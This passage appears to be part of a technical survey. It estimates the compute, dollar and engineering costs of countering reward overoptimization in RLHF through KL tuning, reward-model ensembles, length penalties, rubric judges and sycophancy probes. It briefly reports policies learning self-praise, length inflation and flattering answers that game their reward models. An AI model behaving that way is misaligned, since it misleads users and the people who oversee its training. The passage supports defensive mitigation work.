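A common rule of thumb is that running a language model takes 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Updating the weights takes about 6, because it requires running the model forward and then computing the gradient, which is roughly twice as much work. A reinforcement learning step therefore takes about 2 operations per policy parameter to generate each answer token, 2 to run the reference model on it, 2 to run a reward model as large as the policy, and 6 to update the policy. The figures in the table are calculated from this rule, not measured.

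| Reward models | Generate | Reference | Reward | Update | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, as large as the policy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | – |
| Five, each as large as the policy | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 67% |
| One, a tenth of the policy's size | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 10.2 | – |
| Five, each a tenth of the policy's size | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 8% |

Five small reward models can take less compute than one large one, but they aren't necessarily the better choice. On the T5 summaries, a single larger model beat five smaller ones, even though the five together needed about 28% more operations.

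A length penalty adds almost nothing to these totals, and neither does a larger β if the pipeline already runs a reference model. Adding a KL term to a pipeline without one raises the total from 10 operations to 12, or 20%. Gradient regularization adds about 6 operations because it computes a second gradient on the same answers. Dropping the KL penalty removes 2, so the total is about 16, or 33% more than the 12 in an ordinary step.

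The percentages are smaller if training reuses the same answers for several updates. Coste and colleagues made four passes of PPO updates over each batch, which raises the update from 6 operations to 24 and the total from 12 to 30. Five full-size reward models would then add 27% to the total.

### Why hours differ from operation counts

Generation takes longer than you would expect from its 2 operations. The policy writes one token at a time, and the GPU reads all the weights from memory for each one, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. A reward model processes a finished answer all at once. Suppose generation takes 60% of a step's time, the update 30%, and the reference and reward models 5% each. Running five reward models in turn instead of one would then add 20% to the step, compared with 67% if time were proportional to the number of operations.

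The rule works well for scoring alone. Fu and Xue found that an ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took 4.04 times as long as one. The rule is less accurate for updates. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on eight A100s, a full update took 2.48 seconds. A step that ran the model forward but computed gradients only for a tiny added network took 0.60 seconds, or 24% as long, whereas the rule predicts a third. Sharing gradients between GPUs and adjusting billions of weights probably account for much of the difference.

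Memory can be a harder limit than time. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so five such reward models need 70 GB and nearly fill an 80 GB GPU, without counting the memory needed to score answers. A team can load the models one at a time, store them at lower precision or put them on a separate machine, but each option takes some engineering work.

Longer answers take more compute, so a length correction can save as much compute as it uses. When Zhao and colleagues used their corrected reward model in GRPO, answers averaged 999 characters instead of 1,285, about 22% fewer, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4%. If tokens fell in proportion, the trained assistant would also need about a fifth less compute per answer when serving users. In the science runs in *Rubric Dropout*, by contrast, Yang and colleagues report that every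 answer from the full-rubric policy late in training ran to the length limit.

### Training reward models

Retraining a reward model is cheaper than many teams might expect if the preference comparisons already exist. The times below come from the papers, and the GPU-hours and dollar costs are calculated from them.

| Job | Reported time | GPU-hours | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model, 30,000 comparisons | 43 minutes on eight A100s | 5.7 | $11 |
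| The same with a fitted length correction | 32 minutes on eight A100s | 4.3 | $9 |
| Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts | About 700 A100-hours | 700 | $1,400 |

Training five 7-billion-parameter reward models would take about 29 GPU-hours, or $57. Collecting the comparisons would be far more expensive, because labelling 30,000 pairs at an assumed two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. That is a strong reason to start with fixes that reuse existing labels.

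Training with the length correction by Zhao and colleagues appears 25% faster only because the reward model gets fewer updates. Of the 938 steps, 349 update only the small network (about 6,400 parameters) that predicts reward from length, so the reward model learns from 37% fewer batches than in ordinary training.

A team can probably skip the small network at first. Replacing it with a straight line gave a length-adjusted win rate of 71.7% under best-of-8, compared with 72.6% for the full method. The line's slope and intercept don't need to be fitted, because multiplying length by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the size of its correlation with the reward. The correction is then just one extra term in the training loss, the absolute correlation between reward and length.

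Coste and colleagues spent 700 GPU-hours on best-of-n, or about 0.2 GPU-seconds per answer, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. At that rate, 64 answers to each of 300 prompts, enough to choose n for an ordinary product, would take about 1.1 GPU-hours. Even if a larger policy made the job five times slower, it would cost around $11.

Most of the compute for best-of-n goes into running it. At n = 16, with a reward model as large as the policy, generating and scoring the answers to each request takes 16 × (2 + 2) = 64 operations per parameter and token, compared with 2 for generating a single answer. This 32-fold increase applies to every request for as long as the product runs, whereas a training run happens only once.

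### Cheaper ensembles

The merged mixture-of-experts reward model that Fu and Xue built took about 2 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for a conventional model and 4 hours for an ensemble of four separate models. It scored 83.8 answers a second, about the same as the conventional model, while the ensemble scored 20.7. At these rates, scoring 100,000 answers would take about 20 minutes with the merged model and 80 minutes with the ensemble.

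Merging saves about 3 hours of machine time in total, or $6 if those are single-GPU hours at the assumed price. Writing and testing the mixture-of-experts code would take at least several days. For a small team, the plain ensemble costs less at this scale, and merging makes sense only with much larger models or frequent retraining.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three output heads on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter model and used the lowest of the three scores. The shared model needed one pass over the comparisons. Three separate reward models needed three passes each, because an ensemble trained for a single pass didn't prevent overoptimization. The shared model therefore takes about a ninth of the training compute. It also needs little more memory than a single reward model, although the paper gives no figures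 for training hours or memory.

Policies trained on the two versions reached similar gold rewards in this simulation. However, in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the multi-head model was less accurate than a single reward model, so the best reason to try one is that it needs few resources. A team that tries one should check whether the heads ever disagree.

### Grading a rubric in one call or ten

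A rubric replaces the reward model's single pass with a judge model that processes the criteria and generates verdicts. The compute required can vary severalfold depending on how a team splits the criteria into calls. The worked estimate here assumes a 100-token prompt, a 500-token answer, 200 tokens of instructions to the judge, and ten criteria of 30 tokens each, with 20 tokens for each verdict.

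One call processes 1,300 tokens, while ten separate calls process 8,500 in total because the judge has to process the prompt, answer and instructions again each time. The operation counts in the next table are for a judge as large as the policy. The fees are based on the prices per million tokens that Yang and colleagues quote: $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output with GPT-4o-mini, and $3 for input and $15 for output with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

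| Ten criteria | Operations for the judge | Total per step | Fee for 100,000 answers, GPT-4o-mini | Fee for 100,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 5.2 | 15.2 | $29 | $630 |
| Ten calls | 34 | 44 | $137 | $2,790 |

Compared with the ordinary total of 12, one call adds 27% and ten calls add 267%. A team that hosts its own judge can avoid most of this difference with prefix caching, which stores and reuses the model's work on the opening of a text. If the criterion comes last, the judge processes the shared 800 tokens once and another 50 for each of the ten criteria, for a total of 1,300 tokens, the same as a single call. Putting the criterion first would lose the saving.

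Real runs are larger than this example. The science dataset in *Rubric Dropout* has 29,418 prompts with about 27 criteria each, and the policy generates 16 answers per prompt. Training for 1.3 passes over the data therefore takes roughly 610,000 judge calls. Assuming 2,500 input tokens and 600 output tokens per call, the run would cost about $450 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and about $10,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

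Yang and colleagues therefore train with the cheaper judge and use the stronger one only every 20 steps. Under the same assumptions, grading 1,000 test answers at 30 checkpoints with the stronger judge would cost about $500, which is a small expense for detecting a decline that does not show up in the training score.

### Tuning runs cost more than the fix

Changing the KL coefficient β adds no compute to a training step, but a sweep of four values takes four training runs. In the units of the first table, this is 48 operations instead of 12. If one run takes 100 GPU-hours, the sweep takes 400, or about $800.

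Other adjustments can also require a sweep. An ensemble helps mainly when the KL penalty is too weak for a single reward model, so a team that adds five full-size reward models should also search for a new β. A sweep of four runs at 20 operations each takes 80 operations, almost seven times the original run, so a budget that covers only the 67% increase for a single run will be far too low.

A team can save compute by training all four policies for a quarter of the full length and finishing only the best, which takes the equivalent of 1.75 full runs instead of four. But this may miss failures that appear late, as self-praise did in the planted-bias experiments. If β acts mostly as early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, comparing checkpoints from one complete run avoids this risk and uses a quarter of the full sweep's compute.

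### Paying for evaluation

Papadatos and Freedman are unusually open about evaluation costs. GPT-4 cost them about $0.04 a query, and the main experiment with their sycophancy probe used about 7,500 queries, for $300. The judge compares neutral feedback with the feedback for a liked poem and with the feedback for a disliked poem, and it sees each pair in both orders, so each poem needs four queries. One measurement on 300 poems therefore took 1,200 queries and cost $48.

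Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, but it is hard to avoid because the verdict can depend on the order. In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the two comments. Asking it to reason step by step first raised this to 27.5%. GPT-4 Turbo cost a third as much but was less consistent.

Prices have since fallen. If each query takes 1,300 input tokens and returns a one-letter answer, it would cost about $0.004 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 7,500 queries would cost around $30, so judge fees are no longer a good reason for a small team to skip a sycophancy test.

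Human evaluation still takes a lot of time, partly because detecting small improvements requires large samples. A team needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level. At two minutes each, they would take one person 26 hours. A team could reasonably have a judge model make all 780 comparisons and have people check perhaps 100, concentrating on those where the judge gave inconsistent verdicts.

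### Estimating the engineering time

None of the papers discussed in this section reports person-days, so the estimates below are based on what each change requires someone to build. They assume one engineer who already knows the pipeline and exclude time spent waiting for training runs.

Open training libraries provide some of the building blocks. The widely used libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl all expose the KL coefficient as a setting and accept a custom reward function, which can apply a length penalty, take the minimum of several scores or call a rubric judge. TRL's GRPO trainer also accepts several reward functions and adds up their weighted scores, which is enough for a mean ensemble. Defaults change between versions, and some versions of that trainer set the KL coefficient to zero, so a team should check that the KL penalty is switched on before tuning it.

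With this support, changing β takes minutes, and setting up a fair comparison takes a day or two. A length penalty takes one line in the reward function, plus a day to measure the bias and choose α. Rubric dropout also takes about one line. Yang and colleagues seed the random choice with the prompt's identifier and the training step so that the same criteria are dropped for every answer to a prompt. Their version that drops similar criteria together also needs a program that groups criteria by text similarity, run once before training. That might take another day or two.

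A sycophancy probe takes longer to build because it needs labelled examples. Papadatos and Freedman had GPT-4 write a sycophantic and an honest answer to each of 53 open-ended questions, then checked every answer by hand. They also had to check that the reward models' base models could classify the film reviews correctly, since agreeing with a wrong user is sycophantic only if the model can identify the right answer. Llama 2 did well on positive reviews and poorly on negative ones, so they swapped the answer options to test whether it was biased towards positive answers, and found that it wasn't. Problems like this can turn a two-day job into two weeks.

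The probe also needs the reward model's internal activations. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer and chose layer 16. Software that serves reward models may return only the final score, and a commercial judge usually gives no access to activations, so only a team that runs its own reward model can realistically use this method.

Retraining a reward model takes perhaps three to five days if the team has working code and clean data. Without them, it more likely takes several weeks. Building a judging service is probably the largest job, because someone has to write the rubrics, test the judge against human verdicts, and handle failed calls and malformed output across hundreds of thousands of answers per run. If a failed call silently returns a score of 0, training will penalize a good answer because of a network error.

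### Which changes need wider agreement

A small team can usually decide on its own to tune β, train an ensemble, balance the loss or monitor a stronger judge. These changes are meant to make training follow an agreed target more closely.

Other changes alter what the model is trained to do. Penalizing agreement or giving less weight to thumbs-up ratings may lower user ratings, given evidence that people often prefer flattering answers. A length penalty can reduce time spent in the product, and a rubric defines what counts as a good answer, so the people responsible for the product's metrics should have a say in both. They should also have a say in any rule that allows a failed sycophancy test to block a release.

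It is best to agree on an acceptable fall in user ratings before training starts. For example, the team and the product owner could agree to accept a two-point fall in thumbs-up ratings if the assistant endorses half as many false claims and still agrees with users who are right. Without such an agreement, they may reverse several weeks of work when they first see ratings fall.

### The costs side by side

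All working times in this table are estimates, and the compute figures use the operation counts above. They exclude tuning runs unless the table mentions them.

| Change | Extra compute | Work needed | Skills and access required | Main maintenance burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning β | None per step; four runs to test four values | 1–2 days | Training configuration | Retune when the spread of rewards changes |
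| Best-of-n | 32 times the compute per served answer at n = 16 with a full-size reward model | 1–2 days | A trusted judge to choose n | Recalibrate for each new policy or reward model |
| Length penalty in the reward | Almost none | 1–2 days | Reward function | Measure the bias again for each reward model |
| Length term in DPO | Almost none | 1 day | Training loss | Retune when the comparisons change |
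| Length-corrected reward model | None per step; 4–6 A100-hours to retrain a 7B model | 3–5 days | Reward-model code and comparisons | Repeat the correction at each retraining |
| Rebalanced or relabelled comparisons | None per step; one retrained reward model | 1–3 weeks | Labellers or a trusted judge | Audit each new batch of labels |
| Five separate reward models | 8% to 67% per step | 3–7 days | Reward-model code and enough GPU memory | Retrain all five when the data changes |
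| Several heads on one reward model | Almost none | 3–5 days | Reward-model architecture | Check that the heads still disagree |
| Agreement penalty with a probe | Almost none | 2–3 weeks | Activations and labelled examples | Refit the probe for each reward model |
| Calibration reward for hedging | Almost none if a program checks the answers | 1–2 weeks | Questions with known answers | Replace questions that become too easy |
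| Rubric with ten criteria, one call | 27% per step with a full-size judge, or judge fees | 3–6 weeks | Subject knowledge and a tested judge | Revise criteria and retest the judge after updates |
| Rubric dropout | None | 1 day | An existing rubric reward | Check for duplicates when criteria change |
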